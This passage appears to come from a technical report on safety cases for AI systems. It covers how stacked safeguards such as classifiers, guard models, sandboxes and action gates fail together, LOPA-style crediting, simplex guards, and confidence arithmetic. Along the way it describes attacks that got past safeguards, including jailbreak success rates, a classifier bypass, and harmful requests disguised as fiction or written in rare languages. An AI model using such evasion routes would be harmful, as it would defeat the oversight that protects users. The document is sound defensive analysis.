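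The correlations for identical inputs were misleading in a different way. The failures of one filter and one probe had a correlation of 1, but only because neither safeguard blocked any of the 800 attack prompts. The guard model blocked 786 of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always running the same prompts without safeguards too, which would expose this kind of false match.

The calculations for the assembled stack were too low in every comparison that had enough data to reveal a difference:

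| Test | Calculated from separate tests | Measured on the assembled stack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled, Vicuna, all seven safeguards | 1.7% | 2.3% (too few successes to compare) |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, Vicuna, without the guard model | 47% | 57% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, Llama 2, without the guard model | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Harmless requests refused, Vicuna, all seven safeguards | 60% | 83% |

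Four pairs of safeguards on Vicuna showed the same pattern, with gaps of about 7 to 9 percentage points. No pair stopped more attacks than its stronger safeguard did alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between safeguards, but for harmful requests, luck could explain much of the gap. The calculation counts a request as fulfilled only if the attack succeeded in every separate test, so one unlucky run makes the request look safe. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on about 74% of requests. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, the joint miss formula implies that two such runs would both succeed on about 67%, so even two useless safeguards would appear to help. The rates predicted from the separate tests were roughly the same for three of the four pairs. Combining separate attack runs in this way can therefore understate the risk even when the safeguards do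 not interact.

The false refusals are better evidence that the safeguards interact. The assembled stack refused 23 of 100 harmless requests that no single safeguard had caused the system to refuse. This gap was identical in all three repetitions, and the harmless requests involved no search for a successful attack. Two of the safeguards change what the model receives or which of several answers the user sees, and together they seem to have caused refusals that neither caused alone.

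Alotaibi and Ahmed used old, small models and single exchanges, so the exact gaps may not apply to current models. Their results also depended on the attack. The guard model let through 3% of attempts under the first attack but 19% under a second, which used about a thirtieth as many trial prompts. The 2.3% figure for all seven safeguards comes from the first attack, and the second might well have succeeded more often.

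### The price in tests

Direct measurement avoids these errors, but it requires a very large number of tests when the claimed risk is low. Suppose a company wants to show that three safeguards fail together at most once in a million cases. If each safeguard passes 300 tests without a failure, the rule of three puts each failure rate below 0.01 with 95% confidence. If the failures are independent, the joint rate is then below 0.01³, or one in a million.

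| Tests without a failure | What they support | Does it require independent safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| 300 on each of three safeguards (900 in all) | A joint failure rate of one in a million | Yes |
| 900 on the assembled stack | A joint failure rate of 1 in 300 | No |
| 3 million on the assembled stack | A joint failure rate of one in a million | No |

Each of the three bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can be at least 85% confident that all three hold. To raise this to 95%, it needs about 410 clean tests per safeguard instead of 300.

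If the failures are independent, the tests support the joint rate with more than 85% confidence. If one or two of the individual rates were below 0.01, the joint rate could exceed one in a million only if another were high enough to compensate. If the joint rate did exceed one in a million, the chance of passing all 900 tests would be at most 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 8,500. By the same reasoning, 100 clean tests per safeguard would support a joint rate of no more than one in a million with 95% confidence.

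Almost all the doubt is therefore about whether the safeguards fail independently, which the separate tests do not examine. Suppose one case in 10,000 defeats all three safeguards at once. The joint failure rate is then at least 100 times higher than claimed, but the chance that any of the 900 tests includes such a case is only about 9%. To show by testing alone that shared causes defeat all three safeguards in fewer than one case in a million, the company would need the same 3 million clean tests it was trying to avoid.

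The saving is real only if the company has another reason to believe the failures are independent. Engineers might find one for the sandbox (S) and the network rules (N) by inspecting the code and confirming that they run on separate machines. The company has no comparable reason for I and O, which share a base model. The comparison also assumes that the safeguards do not interact and that each safeguard's tests resemble the cases it receives in use.

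Direct tests are practical for less ambitious claims. In the fault tree for the example system, an estimated 0.0014 of hostile sessions cause harm. If that is correct, the company would need about 31,000 hostile sessions to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.002. A program could probably run that many, but human testers spending an hour on each session would need about 15 person-years.

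### Diagnosis and change

Measuring the whole stack does not show which safeguard failed. In 10,000 hostile sessions, the company should expect about 14 harmful ones. The total would be the same whether most came from the shared weakness C or from the gate on actions (G), but the company would need to fix something different in each case.

The company can learn more by logging what every safeguard does during the test. It could then distinguish harmful answers from unauthorised actions and see when both classifiers missed a case, but not whether they missed it for the same reason. It also could not see how O handles requests blocked by I, unless it let those requests continue in an isolated copy of the system.

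A good overall result can also hide dependence on a single safeguard. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna, the guard model alone stopped almost as many attacks as all seven safeguards together, while the other six let through more than half. Someone who saw only the result for the whole stack might think the system had seven effective layers of protection.

To check for this, the company could repeat the test with each safeguard switched off in turn. For the example system, that takes seven configurations, including the one with everything on, while a full factorial test takes 64. These tests would reveal a single safeguard that the whole stack depends on, but not a pair in which either can make up for the loss of the other.

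The result also applies only to the combination the company tested. In a modular argument, someone who changes the sandbox can recheck that module and the ones that rely on it, but if the sandbox changes after a whole-stack test, the company has no measurements to show which part of the result still holds. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3, they found that the number of universal expert-guided attacks had fallen from ten to none in biology but had stayed the same or risen in the other four fields.

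Even a fix for a known problem changes the tested system. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the reported bypass, but The Decoder notes that it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated both the original and the updated safeguards. A company that changes a classifier every few weeks could perhaps repeat an automated test of 31,000 sessions each time, but probably not one of 3 million.

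## Resting the argument on fewer safeguards

A company that cannot repeat a large test after every change needs a safety argument that is unaffected by most changes. It can get one by crediting fewer safeguards, which means counting the effects of fewer safeguards when it estimates the risk. It keeps the others running but assumes that they stop nothing.

Suppose the company credits only the gate on actions (G), the sandbox (S) and the network rules (N) against unauthorised actions. That leaves 8 possible states instead of 64, and at most 18 modules and links to check (three modules with up to five links each) instead of 36. Retraining a classifier does not change the estimate, provided the new version does not interfere with G, S or N. The company still has to check for interference, because an uncredited safeguard can raise the risk, as the detector that overloaded the reviewers did.

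### Layers of protection analysis

Engineers at chemical plants use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide which safeguards to credit. They take one accident, estimate how often something sets it off, and multiply that frequency by the failure probability of each safeguard that passes certain tests. They then compare the result with a target. According to *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020), a US engineering body and several companies, including Dow, developed the method in the 1990s. Some companies used it to reduce the number of accidents that needed a full risk analysis. UK fuel depots adopted it after the Buncefield explosion of 2005.

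Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces the tests from a draft of the international standard IEC 61511. A safeguard earns credit only if it is:

- specific, meaning that engineers designed it solely to prevent or limit one hazardous event
- independent of the other layers that protect against that event
- dependable, with a design that deals with both random and systematic failures
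- auditable, so that engineers can regularly check that it still works.

It must also reduce the risk at least tenfold and be available at least 90% of the time. The draft lists typical credits:

| Layer | Typical probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Control loop | 0.1 |
| Operator responding to an alarm | 0.1 |
| Trained operator, not under stress | 0.01 |
| Operator under stress | 0.5 to 1 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 |
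| Vessel rated above the highest pressure it could face | 0.0001 or lower |

In the draft's worked example, a reactor loses its cooling water about once in ten years. The engineers claim 0.1 each for control of ignition sources, a temperature control loop, an alarm and restricted access, and 0.01 for a relief valve. The result is one fire in ten million years. But the control loop can also start the accident by failing. It then earns no credit as a layer, and the frequency is ten times higher. A rule in the current standard, which HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* quotes, restricts such double roles. If one device's failure could both create the danger and disable the safeguard, the plant's control and safety systems may not share it, unless an analysis shows that the risk is acceptable. (HSE is the UK's Health and Safety Executive.)

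Chambers warns against analysing only one cause of an accident. In his example, five causes can overfill a fuel tank, and the target is one explosion in ten million years. If the analysis includes only the worst cause, the site needs an extra safeguard that fails at most once in 60 demands, but adding up all five causes tightens that limit to about once in 220. The company in the example system would likewise have to add together the sessions in which a user pushes the model to attempt an unauthorised action and those in which the model attempts one unprompted.

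### Which of the six safeguards would count

The tests give very different results for the two pathways.

| Safeguard | Result of the tests | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's trained behaviour (R), against unauthorised actions | Fails, because its own failure starts the event | None |
| R, input classifier (I) and output classifier (O), against harmful answers | Nobody has shown that they fail independently | 0.1 for all three together |
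| G | Passes once it no longer depends on S | 0.1 |
| S | Passes for actions against the company's own machines | 0.01 |
| N | Passes for actions against outside addresses | 0.01 |

Primatech, a consultancy, notes that the same safeguard may count for one hazard and not for another. R, for example, is a barrier between request and answer when a user asks for dangerous information, but it has already failed by the time the model attempts an unauthorised action, as the control loop had in the reactor. The company could still use R's failure rate of 0.1 as the frequency of attempts, but here it assumes the worst case, in which every hostile session includes an attempt.

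G and S each rely on the other, so they don't yet pass the independence test. The company could fix this by running G on a machine that no tool can reach and making the sandbox the only place where a tool can start. G's independence from the main model is easier to defend because G consists of written rules, and Yang detected no correlation between rules and model judges.

S and N block different ways out, so the company has to add the probabilities of two accidents. An action reaches the company's machines if G and S both fail, and it reaches a forbidden outside address if G and N both fail. The estimated fraction of hostile sessions that end in an accident is therefore 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.002. The fault tree gave 0.00015 for the same pathway, about a thirteenth as much, mainly because it credited R.

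The loss is much greater for harmful answers. Three safeguards cannot all fail at once more often than the best one fails, so the company may claim one tenfold reduction. That leaves an estimate of 0.1, 80 times the fault tree's figure of 0.00125. Even this estimate depends on the mix of requests. Safeguard I missed 6% of harmful requests in March but 24% in April, which is too many for the minimum tenfold reduction. A company that needs a stronger claim about harmful answers will have to test the whole stack.

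Adding a human reviewer may not help either. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, explains that an operator must detect the danger, decide what to do and act, all without relying on another layer. HSE would refuse credit for an operator who depended on the control system's own sensor or had other demands on their time. A reviewer who sees only what O flags therefore adds no independent layer, because they never see the answers O misses.

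Chambers also considers LOPA poorly suited to complex systems, where dependent failures violate its central assumption that safeguards fail independently. *Cyber LOPA* (2020) points out that a plant's control and safety systems also no longer count as independent once analysts consider cyberattacks. The company should therefore use LOPA to find which safeguards to examine more closely, and be careful about multiplying the credits.

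### Guards and simple backups

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting simpler guards around AI parts. They arrange designs along a spectrum by how much the safety argument relies on the AI parts, from fully to not at all. Engineers had earlier used similar methods for purchased software whose development they could not inspect.

A guard sits between an untrusted component and the outside world and passes or blocks each action. The safety argument needs three claims: every action goes through the guard, the guard blocks every harmful one, and blocking leaves the system in a safe state. It needs no claim about how the component behaves. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) mention aircraft in which simple monitors check complex subsystems, and pacemakers in which a hardware-only safety core backs up more complex software.

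Some systems cannot simply stop, so engineers add a backup that can take over. The simplex design has a complex controller that normally runs the system, a simple controller that engineers have checked thoroughly, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor must switch while the simple controller can still recover the system.

A warehouse robot might have a learned controller that chooses its speed and a simple one that can only brake. A monitor uses a rangefinder to measure the distance to the nearest fixed obstacle ten times a second. At 3 metres per second, the robot covers 0.3 metres between measurements. If it needs 2 metres to stop, the monitor has to switch to the braking controller whenever it measures less than 2.3 metres. The safety argument depends on the rangefinder, the monitor and the brakes, so the company can retrain the learned controller without changing the argument,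 as long as the robot's top speed and braking distance stay the same.

The example assistant can safely withhold an answer or refuse to start a tool. An agent halfway through repairing a database is more like the moving robot, because stopping might leave the database unusable. A simplex design for such an agent could save a copy of the database before each repair and have a short, well-tested program restore that copy when the monitor intervenes. This design would not help with irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

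AI developers also speak of guardrails, and York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which published a white paper on them in December 2024, called them a growing trend in discussions of AI risk. But many of these guardrails are trained models. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model fine-tuned to classify inputs and outputs. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) notes that it judges whether text is harmful but does not decide which tools an agent may use, and argues that system architects must specify such boundaries because a model cannot learn them from data. In a safety case, Llama Guard belongs with I and O, and a company that puts it around another model has added a learned safeguard that needs its own argument.

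Some guards need learned parts. For example, a program that keeps a self-driving car away from other vehicles has to recognise them first. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest surrounding such a guard with simpler or different guards, and adding layers until the outermost guards are conventional software.

### When one safeguard may be perfect

The LOPA credit of 0.01 for the sandbox is odd, because code either has a way out or does not. Littlewood and Rushby developed a method for safeguards of this kind. It grew out of a problem in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it had no faults. It was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hardwired and so simple that its design might contain no faults.

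Call the complex system A and the simple one B. On a random demand, A fails with probability p_A. B is "perfect" if no demand would ever make it fail dangerously, and p_B is the probability that it is imperfect. The derivation takes four steps:

1. A perfect B never fails, so the two can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Suppose the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails every time A does. Then P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
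3. By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side equals P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × p_B.
4. B either has a fault or it does not, whatever demand arrives. Its imperfection therefore reveals nothing about whether A fails on this particular demand, and the first factor is just p_A.

The result is

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The fourth step would be wrong for two ordinary classifiers, because both tend to miss the same hard requests. A request's difficulty affects whether B fails on it, but not whether B has any fault at all.

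Suppose assessors at Sizewell B put the chance of a design fault in the hardwired system at 1%. The bound is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one failure in 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for problems that affect both systems, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value, since UK assessors often refuse to accept claims much lower than that for any system. By the rule of three, the assessors would need about 3,000 clean tests of the primary system to support the total of two in 100,000, compared with 150,000 if they tested both systems together and used no other evidence.

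The company cannot apply the result to the whole gate. In the fault tree, G lets through 10% of the actions it should block, so it is certainly imperfect and p_B is 1. But one rule inside the gate might be perfect for one harm. For example, the rule could let tools read a customer's original files but never change them, with every edit going to a copy. This prevents deleting, overwriting and moving the originals, so the company doesn't need a separate subclaim for each. If the model tries to change an original in 10% of hostile sessions, and engineers are 99% confident that the rule has no fault, the bound is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

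The company has a 99% chance of never losing an original this way and a 1% chance that it could lose one in as many as 10% of hostile sessions, so it should not expect to lose one file in every 1,000 hostile sessions. If it would regard the second outcome as a catastrophe, it should consider the 1% as well as the product of 1% and 10%.

The derivation also treats demands as random, but an attacker who finds a fault in the rule will push the model towards the actions that the fault allows. A's failure rate would then be higher when B is imperfect. The company can allow for this by setting p_A to 1, which leaves a bound of 0.01.

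The method doesn't help when one safeguard is a trained classifier, because p_B is then 1 and the bound is just the failure rate of the other safeguard. Littlewood and Rushby say that a single failure in testing disproves the claim of perfection, and that engineers must then replace the whole channel. Any useful classifier would fail at least once in testing, so under this rule it would have to be replaced.

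Even for a small rule, the company has to justify its 99%. Engineers can inspect the code, test it and prove mathematically that it meets its specification. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* describes another source of support, the operating record of earlier, similar systems. This record would help a company that has used almost the same file rule in several products.

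### Two legs of evidence

Safety engineers sometimes support one claim with two separate arguments, called legs. The company might support the file rule with a proof that the code never opens an original for writing, and with thousands of failed attempts to change originals. The claim can be false only if both legs are unsound.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the proof is unsound and a 10% chance that the tests are misleading. If the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.5%. But both may use the same list of folders that hold customers' originals. If the hosting software also keeps originals in a temporary folder that is missing from the list, neither the proof nor the tests cover that folder. If errors in the list account for 3 percentage points of both the 5% and the 10%, the chance that both are wrong is about 3.1%, roughly six times as high as if they were independent.

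Littlewood and Rushby describe a similar link between two safeguards. If assessors see A fail in testing, they may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, which could lower their confidence in B. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, also deals with this problem. The product p_A × p_B holds when both values are known, but an assessor who is uncertain about them may have reason to raise or lower both together.

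Legs about learned safeguards probably share even more assumptions. For classifier I, the company could combine test results with an analysis of the patterns inside the model that respond to harmful requests. To find those patterns, the researchers would need examples of harmful requests, which they might take from the same collection as the tests. If that collection contained few requests in rare languages, both legs would be weak for those languages. The company could reduce the overlap by giving the two teams different examples and separately written definitions of harm. Before adding the second leg, it should list the assumptions behind each leg and check for any they share.

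### Whether extra layers can hurt

Crediting only a few safeguards raises the question of why the company should keep the rest. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that each extra layer makes the whole defense harder to think about, which makes a mistake in the safety case more likely. More components also interact in more ways and give attackers more to exploit. A sufficiently capable attacker may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort, in which case the money would have been better spent on one strong layer. To support a claim that a superintelligent AI is aligned, he would much prefer one strong argument with easily checked steps to several vaguer ones.

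A company adding a safeguard should worry more about whether it could interfere with the others than about whether it is weak. Suppose three safeguards leave a risk of 0.002 per hostile session, and the company believes that a fourth will halve it. If the fourth does nothing, the risk is still 0.002. But if it has a 99% chance of halving the risk and a 1% chance of disabling the other three, so that every hostile session succeeds, the expected risk is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.011. That is more than five times the risk without the fourth safeguard, and almost all of it comes from the possible interference.

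OscarD also gives reasons for keeping many layers. People are bad at constructing rigorous safety arguments, so it is sensible not to depend too much on any one argument. A weak layer may also delay an attacker, reveal an attack in progress or make the attack require more resources. One commenter replied that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a very good one is rarely 100% effective, and that they do not see the choice as one between many weak barriers and one strong one. OscarD answered that budgets are limited, so developers still have to choose between a few stronger layers and many weaker ones.

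Complexity is a much stronger reason to leave a weak safeguard out of the argument than to stop running it. If the company credits safeguard I, it has to defend a miss rate that changes with every new kind of request. If it runs I without credit, it only has to show that I cannot make the credited safeguards worse. Safeguard I still stops most harmful requests, and the company can learn what attackers are trying from the requests it blocks. The main danger is that staff may stop maintaining a safeguard that no longer appears in the argument. One LOPA worksheet that Chambers reproduces guards against this with a separate section for uncredited safeguards.

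### Harms that a simple rule cannot cover

An argument that depends on simple rules can cover only the harms that someone has specified. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a command that removes old data from a database. The command looks normal and is usually harmless, but it is unsafe if the backup has failed. The paper uses this example to show what a trained guardrail might miss, but a rule that checked only the command would also miss the danger.

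The company could write a better rule that allows the command only after a successful backup. The gate would then depend on an accurate report from the backup system, and the next unusual case would need another condition. Each addition makes the gate more useful but weakens the claim that it might be perfect. Yang's set of 174 rules still missed 13% of dangerous actions. At Sizewell B, extra functions such as self-testing helped make the primary system too complex for anyone to claim that it had no faults. A company could avoid this by keeping two gates, a small one for the few harms it can state exactly and a larger one that the safety argument relies on little or not at all.

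A small gate cannot screen for dangerous information, because recognising it takes a trained model. A developer that does not want its safety argument to rely on learned safeguards for this pathway has to limit access instead, for example by offering the model only to people it has vetted.

A safety argument needs to credit more than one safeguard even for a harm that is easy to specify, such as leaving the sandbox, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed. If the company in the example credited S without G, its estimate for actions against its own machines would rise from 0.001 to 0.01, and a single flaw in the isolation software could make even that estimate far too low.

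## How doubt adds up across claims

A company can estimate a risk carefully and still have a safety case that is wrong, perhaps because it overlooked a pathway or tested requests unlike those that users send. In the example system, the fault tree's estimate that 0.0014 of hostile sessions cause harm applies only if the argument behind it is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine such an estimate with the chance that the argument is wrong:

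overall risk = P(case is right) × estimated risk + P(case is wrong) × risk if it is wrong.

Suppose the company estimates the risk at 0.0014 per hostile session and is 80% confident in the argument behind that estimate. If the argument is wrong, suppose that only the model's refusals work, so 10% of hostile sessions cause harm. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 0.0014 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 0.0211, which is 15 times the estimate. An extra safeguard that halved the estimate would lower the overall risk only to 0.0206. Without that safeguard, the company would have to be at least 99.4% confident in the argument to bring the overall risk below 0.002.

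Some mistakes in a safety case would do more damage than others, so the risk if the case is wrong should be an average over the ways it could be wrong. That average is hard to estimate, so Bloomfield (2024) uses an upper bound instead. Many mistakes would do less damage than this bound assumes, which makes the result conservative.

### Twenty claims at 99%

Suppose the top claim requires 20 subclaims to be true, and the company is 99% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, its confidence that all 20 are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Even if they are not, the chance that at least one subclaim is false is no more than the sum of the 20 doubts, which is 20%, so the company can be at least 80% confident that all are true. Its confidence would be 99%, the highest possible, if a single mistake would make all 20 subclaims false and nothing else could make any of them false.

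Dependence between the subclaims could raise confidence in the top claim, but the company cannot assume this without evidence. To guarantee 99.4% confidence in the top claim, it would need about 99.97% confidence in each subclaim.

The problem appears even in small arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) expands the cyber-misuse template that Feakins and colleagues criticised. One fragment contains the claim that the developer would take its model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. Including the assumptions behind these steps, the fragment has seven parts that each need a probability.

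Multiplying the seven illustrative probabilities, which range between 60% and 90%, gives about 17%. The doubts add up to more than 100%, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. Barrett and colleagues calculate that the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part to be 95% confident in the fragment. For the nine claims that remain in Clymer and colleagues' whole-stack argument, 95% confidence in each would guarantee only 55% confidence in all nine together.

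A company cannot raise its guaranteed minimum just by merging claims. If it combines the 20 subclaims into ten pairs and assigns 99% to each pair, the minimum appears to rise from 80% to 90%. But each merged claim is true only if both of the original claims are, so without new evidence the company can guarantee only 98% for each pair, which brings the minimum back to 80%.

Merging claims helps when the company has better evidence for the merged claim than for its parts. For example, if the company tests all the safeguards together, it can replace several claims about individual safeguards with one that the results support directly.

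The same arithmetic puts companies at a disadvantage for being thorough. Barrett and colleagues point out that adding any uncertain claim lowers the total, even if the claim only states an assumption that was already there. A regulator comparing two companies' totals might therefore favour the company that had written down fewer of its doubts.

### Choosing a formula

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts. They no longer do so in general, because the results are always very low and hardly depend on how the argument works. Their newer method chooses a formula according to how the subclaims support the claim above them. They illustrate it with three subclaims held at 90%, 85% and 80%:

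| How the subclaims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, with unknown dependence | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 100% | 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using 89% and 95% for the later subclaims once the earlier ones hold | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the concerns | Average them, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
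| They address the same concerns | Take the highest | 90% |
| They address the concerns in independent ways | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three confidences can produce almost any result from 55% to 99.7%, depending on the formula used to combine them. An assessor who chooses the wrong formula can therefore make a larger error than one who misjudges a subclaim by a few points.

The average is especially easy to misuse. It works when the subclaims cover separate situations, only one of which will arise. Suppose the company is 99% confident that unauthorised actions stay within their limit and 60% confident that harmful answers stay within theirs. An equally weighted average gives 79.5%, but if the top claim requires both to stay within their limits, the company cannot be more than 60% confident in it.

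### Bayesian networks and belief functions

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which facts affect the probability of others. The company can use one to represent a doubt that several claims share. In the example system, suppose the company claims that the input classifier (I) and the output classifier (O) each miss at most 10% of harmful cases, and is 90% confident that its tests resemble real use. If the tests do resemble real use, each claim has a 98% chance of being true. If they don't, each has a 30% chance. Either way, the two claims are independent once we know whether the tests resemble real use.

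| Question | Ignoring the shared doubt | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim about I true? | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Are both claims true? | 83.2% | 87.3% |
| Is at least one claim true? | 99.2% | 95.1% |

The shared doubt means the two claims tend to be false together, which raises confidence when both are necessary and lowers it when either would be enough. The tenfold credit for the harmful-answer pathway requires only one classifier to miss at most 10%, so ignoring the shared doubt would understate the chance of error by a factor of about six.

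The network can also update confidence in one claim when the company learns about another. If monitoring shows that the claim about I is false, the chance that the tests resemble real use falls from 90% to about 20%. Confidence in the claim about O then falls from 91% to about 44%, although nobody has retested O.

However, someone has to supply all these probabilities and decide where the arrows go, which an ordinary argument diagram does not show. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend networks only for the parts of an argument with complicated dependencies. They say that the probabilities in their own example are "plucked from the air", and think the main benefit comes from changing the values to see which ones matter.

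Another approach, Dempster-Shafer theory, separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. An assessor divides a total of 1 among "true", "false" and "could be either". Suppose a reviewer of the claim about I assigns 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The reviewer's belief in the claim is 0.7, and its plausibility is 0.9, which is 1 minus the 0.1 assigned to "false". With an ordinary probability, the reviewer would have to divide the undecided 0.2 between true and false.

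The theory's standard rule for combining two sources multiplies their assignments, discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. If a second reviewer gives the same figures, the combined belief rises to about 0.90. The rule assumes that the sources are independent, so the increase would be unjustified if both reviewers had only read the same test report. Bloomfield and Rushby also object that such methods use a single calculation to try to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. Barrett and colleagues view the theory more favourably because it can represent relationships that simple multiplication cannot.

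### Implausible results and the replies

Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, reviewed 12 published methods for calculating confidence. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or similar approaches, five used Bayesian networks and one used weighted averages. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Graydon and Holloway reproduced many of the inventors' own examples and changed the inputs to see whether the results remained plausible.

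In one example, a system was safe only if engineers had found every hazard. When confidence in the hazard list fell from 85% to 0.01%, one method for combining confidence lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Other methods let 19 strong subclaims outweigh one that was almost certainly false. Some results also depended on how the author divided the argument. Averaging two subclaims at 95% and 50% gives 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%.

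Graydon and Holloway also found that the inventors usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or against historical cases. Barrett and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway concluded the methods "require further validation" before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply to each example. Their method multiplies by confidence in the hazard list, so the result would fall from 76.5% to 0.009%. They would reject an argument with an almost certainly false subclaim before calculating anything. If engineers divided one test campaign into ten, each part would provide weaker evidence, so the ten subclaims should not all remain at 95%.

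These replies are only partly convincing. Suppose reviewers accept 19 subclaims at 99% and one at 70%. The equally weighted average is about 98%, but confidence that all 20 are true cannot exceed 70%. The new method can also make confidence look too low. In one of its examples, testing supports a claim at 95% and an independent analysis of the code supports it at 90%, which together give 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the two kinds of evidence are independent, and get 89.5%. Adding the analysis thus appears to reduce confidence, although the company could have relied on testing alone and kept its 95%. Even a complete answer to the counterexamples would not show that the calculated figures predict which systems turn out to be safe.

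### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby treat these calculations as the last part of a broader method called Assurance 2.0. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) presents the method as a response to new kinds of systems, including autonomous ones that rely on machine learning. The method has four main parts that come before the probability calculations.

First, authors make each step of the argument deductive where they can, so that the claim must be true if the statements below it are. They write any extra condition as a side-claim. In the seven-day shutdown example, one day, five days and one day add up to seven only if nobody delays between the stages. The side-claim is that nobody does, which gives reviewers a specific statement to challenge.

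Next, they judge how much the evidence adds to what they already believed. Suppose the company is 90% confident that a safeguard is strong, and a red team then spends a day failing to break it. If a strong safeguard would survive that day 95% of the time and a weak one 80% of the time, confidence rises only to 91%, so the evidence is weak even though the final figure is high.

The authors and outside challengers then search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence, even if sound, supports the claim. Until someone resolves a defeater, every claim that depends on the affected part counts as unsupported.

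Finally, the authors record the remaining doubts and show that the risks are small enough to accept. They must also consider how many small doubts there are. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten minor concerns from an automatic code checker might be acceptable, but 100 would not be.

Barrett and colleagues emphasise searching for defeaters because developers usually want their safety case to succeed. They recommend having challengers within the team, elsewhere in the company and outside it, and compare this to a court in which opposing lawyers correct each other's bias. They cite a missile-defence system in which an external review found a risk of accidental launch. Without serious challenge, a safety case can become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made.

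Unfamiliar risks are still difficult to handle under Assurance 2.0. A developer cannot test its model for kinds of cyberattack that nobody has imagined, so it might promise to monitor for them after release. Someone may doubt that the monitoring would detect them. To accept that doubt, the developer has to assess the risk, but it cannot say how harmful or how likely an unknown attack is. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on the ability to recover from harm.

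### Resolving one defeater

In the example system, suppose the company makes this argument in March:

- **Claim:** I misses at most 10% of harmful requests.
- **Evidence:** I missed 180 of 3,000 test requests, or 6%.
- **Side-claim:** Users' harmful requests resemble the test requests and come in the same mix.

In April an outside reviewer points out that users have been telling one another to try rare languages. This is an undercutting defeater, because the test result may be accurate but no longer support the claim. The company confirms the shift from its records of blocked requests, and safeguard I now misses about 24% of harmful requests. The side-claim and the claim are both false, and every claim that relies on them loses its support.

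The company could weaken the claim to "at most 25%", but it would lose the tenfold credit it wants from I. Instead, it translates rare-language requests into English before I scores them, and retrains I on more requests disguised as fiction. Retraining could make I worse at plain English, so the company tests all three kinds of request again.

| Kind of harmful request | Share in April | Old miss rate | New miss rate |
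|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Disguised as fiction | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| In a rare language | 30% | 50% | 5% |
| Overall miss rate | | 24% | 7.5% |

The claim is true again for April's mix. The company rewrites the side-claim to state that mix and commits to checking it every week. That resolves the defeater, but I might still miss a fourth kind of request that nobody has tested. Even if I missed every request of this kind, the claim would still be true as long as they made up no more than 2.7% of harmful requests. The company can't estimate their share from the requests I block, so its staff review a sample of those I let through. It records the remaining uncertainty as a residual doubt.

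### Asking people and language models

Of the 19 practitioners Barrett and colleagues interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 13 had a negative opinion of using quantitative methods to calculate confidence, and only one had a positive opinion. The other five had no opinion or an unclear one. Some interviewees doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. The interviews recorded practitioners' opinions and did not test how accurately they judge safety cases.

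Barrett and colleagues tried to make the estimates more repeatable by using language models in a version of the Delphi method, which normally uses human experts. They assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst to 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini. Each copy estimated a probability, saw a summary of the others' answers and could revise its own for up to five rounds. The researchers then gave more weight to copies whose estimates had changed less.

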